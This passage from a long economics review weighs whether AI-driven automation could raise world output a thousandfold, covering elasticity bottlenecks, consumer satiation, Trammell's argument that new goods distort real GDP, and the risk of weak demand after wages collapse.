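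The model therefore allows a thousandfold rise as long as no fixed set of tasks must always be done by people. In the slow scenario, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from growth figures in that period which path the economy was on.

### How well anyone knows the elasticity

Jones and Tonetti infer the elasticity of substitution between tasks from estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour. A survey of those estimates by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues finds an average of 0.3. Of two more recent studies they cite, one by Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval finds 0.5 to 0.7, and one by Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5. All these estimates include firms' ability to hand tasks over to machines, so Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between the tasks themselves. They add that computers' share of American income has fallen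 since 2000 even though computing power grew enormously, as one would expect if the elasticity were below 1.

This is good evidence that the elasticity has been below 1 for the changes economists have observed, but much weaker evidence about a thousandfold change, because the formula assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far apart prices move. If one input cost a million times as much as another, firms would have a strong reason to redesign their products around the cheap one. Jones and Tonetti's model leaves limited room for this, since it allows new ways of doing old tasks but keeps the list of tasks fixed. They name new kinds of goods as a subject for future work. The elasticity could instead fall as prices move further apart, since firms tend to make the easy substitutions first. With 5 percent of spending on things in fixed supply, raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8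 would raise the ceiling from 20 times today's output to 160,000 times.

### What might stay scarce

Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Natural resources earn only a small share of income, but a fixed supply of them would still cap output. If their share were 5 percent, the cap would be 20 times today's output with an elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs of 0.5, and 3.6 times with an elasticity of 0.3.

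The reply for land is that builders can add storeys and farmers can raise yields, so a given area can support far more output, though neither creates more land in a particular place, such as a stretch of seafront. For minerals, the reply is that miners can increase supply by turning to poorer ores, and recyclers by recovering metal from scrap, if they have enough machinery and energy. Energy may then become the limit. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, but still names energy as a likely constraint after 2030.

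Trials and experiments take time as well as effort. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many AI systems analyse the results. In *The Great Inflection*, a written debate from 2023, Clancy and Besiroglu discuss a model of research in which every task on a long list must be done. If machines do half the tasks instantly, and the people who used to do them move to the other half, research goes twice as fast. If each year machines take over only 1 percent of the tasks and research gets 1 percent harder, it does not speed up. Researchers can respond by running many trials side by side and using AI to choose more promising candidates. Slow experiments mainly delay new technology, but Binder's calculations suggest that robot factories could multiply output several times with existing technology.

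Laws and institutions could also hold output back. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that migrants from poor countries close more than 40 percent of the wage gap with people born in the United States as soon as they arrive. The same person earns far more in a country with better technology and institutions, which suggests that a large supply of AI workers would not be enough by itself. But governments can change their rules, and the more output a rule prevents, the more a country loses by keeping it. One permissive country might be enough. If it started with 1 percent of world output and grew by 30 percent a year, it would produce as much as the whole world does today within 18 years, as long as it could get the materials and other countries did not stop it. Regulation therefore seems more likely to delay a thousandfold rise than to prevent it.

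The last input that might be scarce is human judgement, since somebody has to choose the questions and check the answers. Jones's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them, on higher pay, because reading scans is only part of the job. However, AI might also learn to choose questions and check answers. Where the law or customers required a human checker, workers who had lost other jobs could do the checking. If checking took up 1 percent of all work today, the whole workforce could check 100 times as much, so output could rise 100-fold before checkers ran short. For output to rise a thousandfold, each checker would have to cover ten times as much, perhaps by checking only a sample.

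### Whether full automation would leave a slow task

Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that they expect people to keep for decades, including calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and argues that the elasticity would then stop mattering. The mathematics supports this, because if every input grows by 30 percent a year, so does output, whatever the elasticity. A low elasticity holds output down only when some input lags, and if robots could do any job, no human task would lag. Land and the length of drug trials would still be limits.

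Besiroglu argues that bottlenecks also create incentives to remove them. As other tasks get cheaper, the ones that still need people become relatively expensive, so investors have a growing incentive to automate them. When they succeed, the productivity gains that had built up in other tasks take effect all at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti leave this out, because new ideas in their model improve machines at every task together and researchers cannot target the scarce ones. Their model also has no separate stock of digital workers that firms could build up by investing in AI.

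Clancy replies that firms have always had this incentive. Wages rose throughout the 20th century, spending on research grew, and machines took over one job after another, but American growth stayed at about 2 percent. Clancy puts the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent even if AI can do most or all of what people do, while Besiroglu puts it at 65 percent. Besiroglu thinks past automation was slow because each machine did a narrow job and firms had to reorganise around it, whereas an AI that could do anything a person can would take over many tasks together.

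Besiroglu also thinks AI could raise output by a factor of 10 to 100 even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks. If the freed workers move to the remaining tasks, the formula gives that range for elasticities between about 0.4 and 0.7, which is roughly what the two recent studies found for capital and labour. At 0.3 the gain would be about sevenfold. All of these gains are far below a thousandfold, so a rise that large would require machines to take over most of the last quarter of tasks too. The history Clancy cites is a good guide to how long that would take if each of those tasks needs its own machine, but not if a single kind of robot can learn them all.

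## The case that consumers would have enough

Timothy B. Lee argues that growth would reach a limit even if robots ended the shortage of workers by doing every job, because people might not want a thousand times as much of what robots make. People want only so many shirts, meals and cars. Once they have enough, they spend more on services, and they want many of those services from another person. Robots can't supply that human attention, and the number of people changes little within a generation. Average living standards would therefore rise until everyone had all the goods they wanted and then stop.

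Waking hours limit how much attention people can give each other. People are awake for about 16 hours a day. If everyone spent eight of those hours looking after somebody else one to one and the other eight being looked after, everyone would receive eight hours of care, which is the highest possible average.

Lee, in the comments under his Understanding AI article, puts the ceiling "at the point where people's material needs are fully met", and thinks we are closer to it than most people realise. He quotes Bill Gates, who said that beyond a certain level of wealth "it's the same hamburger", and compares a man who earns $500,000 a year with one who earns $5 million. The richer man may fly by private jet, but his other advantages are mostly a house in a fancier neighbourhood, better art and more exclusive schools for his children.

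Taken literally, these figures allow for a lot of growth before consumers would have enough. World output is now roughly $14,000 a person. A family of four on $500,000 has $125,000 each, about nine times as much, so the world economy could grow at 30 percent a year for eight years before the average person had that much. The family on $5 million has about 90 times the world average per person, which is still far below a thousandfold rise.

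Satiation can hold back GDP even if people still want more goods. As Trammell explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the value of one more unit only has to fall faster than the quantity rises. If robots made ten times as many shirts and an extra shirt was worth a hundredth as much as before, spending on shirts would fall by nine-tenths. Shirts would then count for very little in real GDP growth, however many more the robots made.

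### Keynes's two kinds of needs

John Maynard Keynes made a similar argument during the Great Depression. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He thought rising incomes might soon satisfy absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. Relative needs, which are for things that make people feel superior to others, may be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. He expected people to turn to non-economic purposes once they had met their absolute needs, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week would satisfy their urge to work.

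The income forecast has been accurate so far. Americans' incomes have grown by an average of 2 percent a year since 1930, which has made them almost seven times richer. But full-time workers in rich countries still commonly work 35 to 40 hours a week, so most people evidently didn't regard seven times as much as enough. This is good evidence against a very low ceiling on how much people want, but weak evidence about whether they would still want more at a hundred times today's income.

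Relative needs might explain why people kept working, and experimental evidence suggests that these needs are strong. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes experiments with Kristof Madarasz in which people would pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that others, chosen at random, could not have it. The product was the same, and the buyers could not impress anyone by buying it because they were anonymous.

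Whether such desires would keep GDP growing depends on what people compete for. If ten families want to live on the same seafront, house prices there rise but real GDP doesn't. If they each want the biggest house in town instead, they may all build bigger houses, and the extra building adds to real GDP even though only one family gets what it wanted. Competition for things that robots can make could therefore keep raising real GDP long after it had stopped making the average person better off.

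### How spending shifts as people get richer

An Engel curve shows how spending on a good changes with income while prices stay the same. The curve for food flattens, since a family that doubles its income does not eat twice as much.

Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, estimated such curves for farm products, manufactured goods and services. They used household surveys from the United States and India, and data on 39 countries since the Second World War. In their model, the ratio in which people buy services and manufactured goods follows

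services ÷ goods = constant × (relative price of services)^(−σ) × C^e

Here C is real consumption, σ is the elasticity of substitution, and e measures how much more strongly demand for services responds to income. If e were 0.3 and prices did not change, a tenfold rise in consumption would double the ratio, and a thousandfold rise would multiply it by eight.

Demand for services responded most strongly to income and demand for farm products least. Comin and colleagues found similar patterns in households at different incomes, and in countries as different as India and the United States, whereas many earlier models assumed that these differences fade as people get rich. In their model, rising income accounts for more than 73 percent of the movement of workers between sectors within countries, and changing prices account for the rest. An earlier study by Timo Boppart, using American data, found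 that income and prices mattered about equally.

These results support one part of Lee's argument, that rich people turn to services. They don't show that wants run out, because people kept spending and only changed what they bought. They also don't show that people want more human attention, since services include insurance, phone contracts and streamed films.

Imas offers narrower evidence that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, with a much larger gap for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell objects that comparing rich and poor people at one date ignores changes in what people can buy. Trammell notes that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. Trammell estimates that society as a whole has become hundreds of times richer since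 then, but it still spends almost nothing on performers, mainly because people have invented so many other things to buy.

### What an hour can absorb

Money is not the only thing consumers run short of. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, treats a household as a small factory that combines goods with its own time. Seeing a play takes a ticket and an evening, so its full price is

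goods bought + (w × hours used)

where w is what the person could have earned in an hour. If a ticket costs $60 and the play takes three hours, the full price is $120 for someone who could earn $20 an hour and $6,060 for someone who could earn $2,000. The full prices of everything a person does must add up to

V + (w × T)

V is income from sources other than work, such as dividends, and T is all the hours the person has. When wages rise, people shift towards activities that use more goods and less time, whereas higher dividends mostly let them work less. In a fully automated economy most income would probably come from owning machines, so V could rise a thousandfold. But once people had stopped working, they would have no more working hours to turn into leisure. If every activity needed goods and time in fixed proportions, as Becker assumes in the simplest version, they would eventually be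 unable to use more money.

A thousandfold rise would take annual world output from $14,000 a person to $14 million. For someone who is awake 16 hours a day, that is about $2,400 per waking hour.

| Amount per person per year | Per waking hour |
| --- | --- |
| $14,000 (world average today) | $2.40 |
| $500,000 | $86 |
| $5 million | $856 |
| $14 million (a thousandfold rise) | $2,397 |

At today's prices, $2,400 an hour is roughly the cost of chartering a small private jet. Some of that money would go to investment rather than consumption. If half of output went into new machines, which fast growth might require, people would have about $1,200 an hour to spend, still far more than almost anyone spends now.

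Some goods take up none of their owner's attention. GDP counts the rental value of a house, for example, whether or not the owner is at home. A $100 million house that would rent for 5 percent of its price adds $5 million a year, so three of them would more than account for the $14 million. However, much of the price of such a house today is for its land, and although robots could build everyone a mansion, they could not put all the mansions in the most desirable places.

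People can also spend more on the same hour by buying better things. Josh You, replying to Lee, imagined a typical person with a giant house, robots for the chores, five-star home cooking and a hypersonic flying car. Such a person would be very rich without using more human labour than people do today. Another reader noted that someone with enough shirts starts to care about better ones. Real GDP counts better quality as extra output if statisticians can measure it. But a handbag that costs 100 times as much does not hold much more, and some of the largest improvements have made things cheaper. The same reader remembered paying between $50 and $2,000 for software tools that are now free.

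Health is the thing people would most plausibly keep wanting. Medical treatment takes little of a patient's time and can add years to their life. The more satiated people are with everything else, the more they should be willing to pay for treatment. Suppose someone has 40 years left to live and is so rich that halving their spending would make each year only 1 percent less good. Over 40 years they would lose the equivalent of 0.4 of a year, so they should be willing to give up half their spending for the rest of their life to live five months longer. Demand like that could support an enormous medical sector, though it would add less to GDP if the treatments were as cheap to make as aspirin.

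### What people pay for a human being

Lee's argument also depends on people still wanting human providers when machines can do the job. In Understanding AI's *Seven big advantages human workers have over AI*, he gives the example of a personal trainer. Books and apps offer the same exercises for much less, but a trainer will be disappointed if the client doesn't turn up. Lee expects most parents to prefer a human nanny for similar reasons, and expensive restaurants to keep using waiters to set themselves apart. Imas adds that Starbucks spent years automating its shops, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each one.

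Several of Lee's readers disagreed. Malcolm Sharpe expects most people to choose AI coaches and therapists once they are better and cheaper, much as people choose films over plays. Another reader, Erick, pointed out that handmade goods make up a very small part of the economy and that even the very rich mostly use things made by machines. In an earlier discussion on Understanding AI, Lee wrote that a "healthy minority" who prefer human waiters, doctors and teachers would be enough to keep workers busy. That may be true, but such a minority would not cap the whole economy if most people were happy with machines, because the majority's consumption could keep rising.

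The experimental evidence is mixed. In work with Graelin Mandel, Imas asked people to bid for art prints. People bid 44 percent more for a human-made print when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but only 21 percent more for an AI-made print. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* also reports that people valued pictures more when they believed a person had made them.

Stories gave a different result. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that AI had. Partway through, they asked readers how much of their participation fee they would give up to finish it. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), those who thought AI had written the story found it less authentic and evocative, but would pay as much as the others to finish it.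 Yet 40 percent of participants said they would pay less for a story by AI.

The two results are compatible, since a print can be unique, while anyone can copy a story. But neither experiment tested nursing, teaching or childcare, where a preference for people would matter most to the economy. The price differences were also small compared with those that full automation could bring. The premium for a unique print was 44 percent, whereas a human tutor could cost a hundred times as much as an AI tutor.

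### How high the ceiling would be

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that people might always want human beings to do some tasks, and calculate how much this would matter. If all the workers whom machines replace move into those tasks, the earlier formula for scarce tasks puts the ceiling at

f^(−1/(1−σ))

where f is those tasks' share of today's economy and σ now measures how readily consumers accept other goods in place of human services. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of today's output.

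| Share of tasks that people want from humans | σ = 1/3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 89 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 10 percent | 32 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 25 percent | 8 | 16 | 100 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think it is realistic to assume that 5 to 10 percent of tasks are reserved for people and that the elasticity is 0.7, which would allow output to rise a thousandfold. They offer little evidence for either assumption, and Lee's figures suggest a larger share. He counts 45 million American jobs that involve serving patients, students, clients or the public, a little over a quarter of the total. If a quarter of tasks were reserved for people, output could reach at most 100 times today's level, even at an elasticity of 0.7.

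But much of the work in those jobs does not need a person. Imas notes that doctors spend much of their time on insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and patients would hardly mind if a machine took those over. Gawain Kripke, another of Lee's readers, suggested that a human carer might only need to look in for ten minutes every two or three hours while robots did the rest. One carer could then look after 12 to 18 people. If only a twelfth of the work in Lee's 45 million jobs needed a person, the share would be about 2 percent and the ceiling would be several hundred thousand times today's output. Nobody knows the true share. Imas told Patel that economists have not collected the data, which would mean asking people how much extra they would pay to keep a human involved in each task.

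The formula also assumes homothetic tastes, meaning that people want the same mix of human and machine services however rich they are. If Imas is right that rich people care more about the human part, the ceiling would be lower than the table's figures. The ceiling would be only about ten times today's output if consumers wanted half of everything from other people, even at an elasticity of 0.7.

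Erdil and Besiroglu think it "very unlikely" that this preference would block explosive growth, partly because output has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold since the Industrial Revolution despite it. That figure looks too high, since growth of 3 percent a year since 1900 would multiply output only about fortyfold, and growth was slower before then. Their conclusion is also about how fast the economy could grow, while Lee's argument is about how large it could get. Even the lowest ceiling in the table would allow 30 percent growth for about eight years.

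If the list of goods never changed, Lee's argument would be hard to refute unless people accepted machines in almost every role. Consumers would run out of space in their homes, then run out of time, and then compete for one another's attention. A British family in 1930 with eight times the usual income could have hired more servants and bought more coal, but it could not have bought antibiotics or a computer at any price.

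## The case that new goods keep wants alive but distort GDP

Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, agrees that people tire of any particular good, but expects inventors to keep creating new ones that people want. Trammell thinks these new goods also make real GDP a poor guide to how much better off people are.

In conversation with Patel, Trammell imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia, where people had horses, yoghurt, yurts and singers, trying to work out what automation would do. The economist might have predicted that everyone would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they could use, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people spent it on new inventions. Trammell, who made the same point to Imas about performers, expects this to happen again, though "it could go either way".

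The story is a good argument against forecasting from a fixed list of goods. It is weaker evidence that human services will stay a small part of the economy, because recordings let one singer perform for millions, but a nurse's care can't be recorded. Imas said in the same conversation that the outcome depends on whether the variety of machine-made goods grows faster than the variety of human services. People invent new services too, such as personal training, which presumably didn't exist in medieval Mongolia.

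In the recorded talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only good is horses. More horses make people better off, but only up to a ceiling, and Trammell thinks a middle-class American today lives above it. Trammell gives everyone the extra horses to keep status out of the comparison. In the talk's model, the ceiling is proportional to the number of different goods, so doubling the variety doubles the highest wellbeing people could reach. Antibiotics count as a new good, but a loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't, because anyone could already buy two loaves. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* quotes the example of Nathan Rothschild from a paper by Trammell and Charles Jones. Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today.

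### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example of how new goods distort GDP starts with an economy that produces only food, in quantities that grow by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. Once quartets are established, their quantity grows by 1 percent a year. Each good adds to wellbeing according to

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), with θ above 1

Here c is the quantity consumed, ū is the most wellbeing the good can provide, and θ measures how quickly extra units lose their value. The constant c̄ is set so that zero units provide zero wellbeing. If ū is 1 and θ is 2, the formula simplifies to c/(c + 1), so one unit provides half the maximum and nine units provide 90 percent.

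The price people will pay for one more unit of a good is proportional to the wellbeing it adds, which is 1/(c + 1)². Spending on the good is this price times the quantity. Suppose people have 10 units of food and 1 of quartets. Spending on food is then proportional to 10/121 and spending on quartets to 1/4, so food makes up about a quarter of total spending. The table shows this economy over a century.

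| Years | Food | Quartets | Food's share of spending | Real GDP growth | Wellbeing | Wellbeing without quartets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 25 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.41 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 115 | 1.6 | 3.5 percent | 1.1 percent | 1.61 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1,315 | 2.7 | 0.4 percent | 1.0 percent | 1.73 | 1.00 |

People have as much food as they would have had without quartets, and music as well, so they are better off in every year. But real GDP grows only about 3.5-fold over the century, compared with 131-fold if nobody had invented the quartet. If statisticians could perfectly measure the one-time gain from the invention, it would raise GDP about tenfold in this example, but the food-only economy would still have a higher GDP after about 65 years.

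This is Baumol's cost disease, except that it doesn't require any task to be left to people. Even if robots did everything, growth would still slow if people wanted a new good whose output rose slowly. Trammell calls this "a mechanism that can generate new bottlenecks forever".

### Old books and new books

In another of Trammell's models, every good eventually becomes free and unlimited, yet GDP growth never changes. Trammell gives the example of books. Old ones such as the *Canterbury Tales* are already free online, so if people wanted nothing else, their consumption could be infinite. But people spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

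Suppose each book takes a century to go from its first sale to being free. If i is the fraction of the century remaining, one unit of spending buys 1/i copies, so output per dollar rises slowly at first and then without limit. As before, the wellbeing each book can provide has a ceiling. Trammell shows that consumers then buy −ln(i) copies of each book. The table groups books that will become free in the same year.

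| Years until free | Quantity bought | Share of all spending | Growth in quantity per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 | 0.11 | 0.4 percent | 10.5 percent |
| 50 | 0.69 | 1.4 percent | 2.9 percent |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 percent | 4.3 percent |
| 1 | 4.61 | 0.2 percent | 21.7 percent |

In every row, share times growth is 0.04 percentage points. With a hundred such groups, real GDP grows by 4 percent a year, and it does so forever because each book that becomes free makes room for a new one. Output of every title eventually becomes enormous, but by then nobody is spending anything on it.

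Each century in this model, measured output multiplies about 55-fold, while wellbeing rises by only a fixed amount. Trammell tentatively guesses that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady since birth rates fell, as growth came to depend more on new kinds of goods than on feeding more people.

Horii reaches a similar result in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2025). In the model, inventors add a constant number of goods each year, each good gets cheaper relative to newer ones as it ages, and very old goods take only a limited share of spending. Real GDP then grows at a steady percentage rate, even though neither the number of goods nor the quantity or quality of any one good grows exponentially.

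However, growth in the books model stays constant only if the time a book takes to become free does too. If AI shortened that time from a century to a decade, the same equations would give growth of 40 percent a year. Trammell accepts a version of this point, that robots that did everything 100 times faster could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. The main doubts are that some inventions need a long series of steps that must be taken in order, and that robots might invent different things than people would have.

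### Two histories with the same ending

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell described two versions of the United States that are physically identical in 1950 and again in 2025. In one, the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave oven in 2006. If spending patterns change with income or differ between people, real GDP growth over the whole period can differ between the two, even with perfect measurement. With the right sequence of events in between, the growth figure could be any number.

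This happens because a good's growth counts for more in years when people spend a lot on it. Suppose everyone in the quartet economy forgets how to play after a century. They are left with 131 times as much food as they started with and nothing else, as if nobody had invented the quartet. Real GDP would have risen 131-fold without the invention. With the quartets' arrival and departure measured perfectly, it would end at about a hundredth of its starting level. Their arrival multiplies GDP by about 10, because people still care about having more food, but their disappearance divides it by about 3,500, because they then account for nearly all spending.

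Trammell concludes that real GDP "is not a quantity". Anson Ho, the interviewer, thought this was partly a matter of words, since physicists measure the work done in moving an object even though, like real GDP, it depends on the route taken. That is fair, but people use real GDP to say how rich a society has become, which is like using the work done to say where the object ended up.

A "thousand times larger" economy therefore means different things in histories with different goods. Trammell imagines a world in which inventing n goods leaves long-run growth at 5/n percent a year. The economy would take 142 years to grow a thousandfold with one good, 280 years with two, and 694 years with five. The society with one good would reach that size first, but its people would be the worst off.

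Even estimates of past growth depend heavily on the method. Greenwood and Uysal (2004), in *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, estimate that economic welfare in the United States grew by between 1.5 and 10 percent a year from 1800 to 2000, depending on the measure. Over two centuries, the low figure compounds to a 20-fold rise and the high one to a 190-million-fold rise.

Going back to measuring output at a single year's prices would not solve the problem. If someone turned the oceans into orange juice, output at last year's prices would be enormous, but most people would gain only a large supply of orange juice.

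GDP is still useful. Trammell agrees that people in countries with higher GDP are nearly always better off, and that within one country a year with higher GDP is usually a better year. The trouble comes when forecasters use GDP to compare possible futures several decades ahead, as they do in any forecast of a thousandfold rise.

### Trammell's odds

Trammell gives a one-in-three chance that growth will hit a permanent bottleneck before it has risen more than tenfold. The possible bottlenecks include natural resources, the human touch, beaches, historical artefacts, clear flight paths for private jets and parts of government. Most of these would hold back GDP only because people want them. A government could remove some of the limits by banning paid human work and the renting of beaches, which would make real GDP explode but leave people worse off.

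In the other two-thirds of cases, robots can make everything, or at least enough that nothing scarce holds back total output. Trammell's central guess for these cases, based on how fast octopuses can multiply, is that growth would peak at a million to ten million times today's rate. But Trammell's middle range runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which leaves a quarter of the probability in these cases below ten times. Adding that quarter of two-thirds to the first third gives a half, so Trammell thinks peak growth is equally likely to be above or below ten times today's rate, or about 30 percent a year.

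That does not imply even odds of a thousandfold rise. Trammell counts a growth rate as the peak if it lasts long enough for the economy to grow tenfold, which takes about nine years at 30 percent. A thousandfold rise at that rate takes about 26 years, though slower growth could also produce one eventually. The odds are Trammell's personal judgement, and Trammell admits to being better at producing ideas than at weighing them.

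### Whether old goods lose their value fast enough

The quartet result requires spending on food to shrink towards nothing as food becomes abundant, which happens if the elasticity of substitution between the two goods is below 1. It does not strictly require a ceiling on the wellbeing from each good. With θ at 2, the elasticity is about 0.5 once people have plenty of both goods.

If the elasticity were exactly 1, people would spend fixed shares of their money on each good. With an even split between food and quartets, growth would stay at 3 percent, and a thousandfold rise would take 234 years instead of nearly 700. If the elasticity were above 1, food would take a growing share of spending and growth would climb back towards 5 percent. Many standard growth models assume that new goods are substitutes of this kind, so enough of the old goods can always make up for not having the new ones.

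Trammell thinks real economies contain both kinds of goods, and that the complements matter most because they raise the ceiling. The evidence for this is mainly examples such as Rothschild's infection. These examples show convincingly that some inventions had no substitute at any price, but not what share of future inventions will also lack one.

### Whether new goods really grow more slowly

Trammell gives two reasons why a wider variety of goods might slow growth. One is that researchers have to divide their effort among more products, so each product improves more slowly. *Second wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes a family of models in which a growing population develops more goods, so the research effort per good stays the same. The other reason is that firms often learn by making things, and they make few units of a product while it is still expensive.

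But plenty of new goods have grown quickly, and Trammell mentions that semiconductors have improved much faster than musical performances. *Sweet Diversity* studies an older case, England between 1600 and 1800, when sugar, tea and coffee were new to ordinary households. By 1800, working-class households spent nearly a tenth of their budgets on them. By 1804–06, imports had reached 23 pounds of sugar and 2 pounds of tea per person. Goods that grow fast and take up that much spending raise measured growth.

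Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) offer a reason to expect this. In their model, firms gradually run out of ways to improve an old technology, but growth continues because new firms bring in technologies with more room for improvement. *Unequal gains from product innovations* (2017) finds that new products can also lower the prices of existing ones. American households earning more than $100,000 had annual inflation 0.65 percentage points lower than those earning less than $30,000. The study attributes the difference to firms launching more products for richer customers, which forced existing products in those markets to compete on price.

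So new goods could push measured growth in either direction. Trammell agrees, and argues only that a slowdown is possible even when robots do all the work. The slowdown would require a good that people wanted badly, that had no substitute, and that even robots could supply only slowly. In the Epoch AI interview, Trammell suggested as an example an advanced nanomachine that takes many steps to build.

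### What could replace GDP

Economists can allow for the fact that rich and poor people buy different things. Jaravel and Lashkari (2024), in *Measuring Growth in Consumer Welfare with Income-Dependent Preferences*, do this by valuing consumption at one constant set of prices. But if no number of horses could make up for the loss of modern medicine, no sum of money would compensate someone for living in the horse economy. Horii asks whether anyone would choose to live 200 years ago with as much money as they liked. For a person who would refuse, the gain since then is infinite in money terms, which doesn't help us compare one century with another.

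Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, propose using what people will pay to stay alive. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value of a statistical life is $10 million. People might pay more for safety because their lives have become better, or because an extra dollar matters less to them. Interest rates help separate the two, since they show how much return people need before they will save a dollar for later. The result is

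growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in the value of life + ρ − interest rate

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future simply because it is later. The formula needs no list of goods and no measure of inflation, and it captures cleaner air and new medicines as well as things people buy.

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put growth in the value of life at 6.0 percent a year, ρ at 1 percent and the interest rate at 4.7 percent. On these figures, lifetime wellbeing grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold over the period. Conventional methods, which feed consumption growth into a fixed formula for wellbeing, show only a doubling. The difference is some evidence that new goods have raised the ceiling.

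But the estimate is fragile. If the right interest rate were 4 percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, wellbeing would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even the main estimate shows it falling by 0.5 percent a year from 1980 to 2024, a period that includes the internet and the smartphone. This may be partly because the figures for 1980 and 2024 come from different sources. In an earlier post, *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell warned that such figures vary greatly with the method, and added that people may have become more afraid of death for other reasons, such as losing their belief in heaven. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* calls the measure a useful exercise but one unlikely to displace GDP soon.

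Trammell does not expect any single measure to serve every purpose GDP is meant to serve. Real GDP growth might still be a reasonable guide to how fast the world seems to be changing, if people focus most on the things they spend most on. Trammell suggests tracking energy consumption to measure how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it. A thousandfold rise in energy use would mean the same thing whatever goods people had invented, but it would be a poor measure of how well they lived, since an LED bulb gives as much light as a filament bulb for a fraction of the electricity.

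## Whether growth needs human buyers

If machines did all the work, most people would lose their wages, and people without an income buy very little. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Reich (2026) describes asking AI enthusiasts in the San Francisco area about this problem and getting no answer. The same worry spread on Wall Street in February 2026, after Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a speculative scenario of economic gloom, described in Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). The owners of the machines would still have money, but they might already have everything they wanted. In that case, an economy able to make a thousand times as much as today's might leave most of its machines idle.

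### An island with idle machines

Imas illustrates the problem with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts with the owners' nets and ladders, and spend all their wages on the same two foods. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When self-operating nets take over the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves, and cheap fish may even leave them better off. Once an automatic harvester picks the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing, and the owners together want only 200 items a day. The machines could supply 10,000, but nobody would pay for the rest.

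In the model that Imas builds from this story, firms make only what people will buy. People buy a baseline amount whatever they earn, and spend part of any further income. Since one person's spending is another person's income, total output is

output = b / (1 − m)

where b is baseline consumption and m is the share of each extra dollar that people spend. Imas assumes that workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents.

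| | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' share of income | 60 percent | 5 percent |
| Baseline consumption (b) | 38 | 40 |
| Spending from an extra dollar (m) | 62 cents | 23.5 cents |
| Output | 100 | 52 |

Output falls by almost half, even though AI has cut prices by 30 percent. It falls largely because Imas assumes that people are close to having enough, so lower prices raise baseline consumption by only 5 percent. If baseline consumption rose from 38 to 80 instead, output would not fall even if workers' share of income dropped to zero.

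In this version, the money that owners save has no effect on the economy. Imas then adds investment, which starts at 15 percent of output. To keep output at 100 after wages collapse, investment would have to rise above 50 percent. Imas considers that unrealistic unless many more profitable projects turn up, and calculates that output would drop to about 37 if owners went on investing only about 15 percent. But an economy on its way to a thousandfold rise might well invest half its output, so the result depends on whether owners would find enough profitable projects.

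### Where the unspent money goes

The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), replies that new output creates new income. If AI companies earn billions, somebody must be buying what they sell, so prices must be low enough for people to afford it. Falling prices also let people buy more with the money they already have. Fortune (2026) reports that the financial firm Citadel made a similar case against the Citrini scenario, and added that mass automation would raise the price of computing until human workers were cheaper for some tasks.

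Every sale is income for someone, so an economy always earns enough to buy what it makes. This is also true on Imas's island, where the owners earn 200 items' worth of income and eat 200 items, so this reply is incomplete without a reason for output to be high.

When people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates normally fall until more projects are worth financing, so investment could make up for weak consumer spending. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy in which workers spend all they earn and owners like holding wealth for its own sake. In their example, automation raises the owners' share of income from 40 to 43 percent and raises what the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls by 7 percent. If it adjusts the rate to keep everyone employed, output eventually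 rises by the full 10 percent, led by investment.

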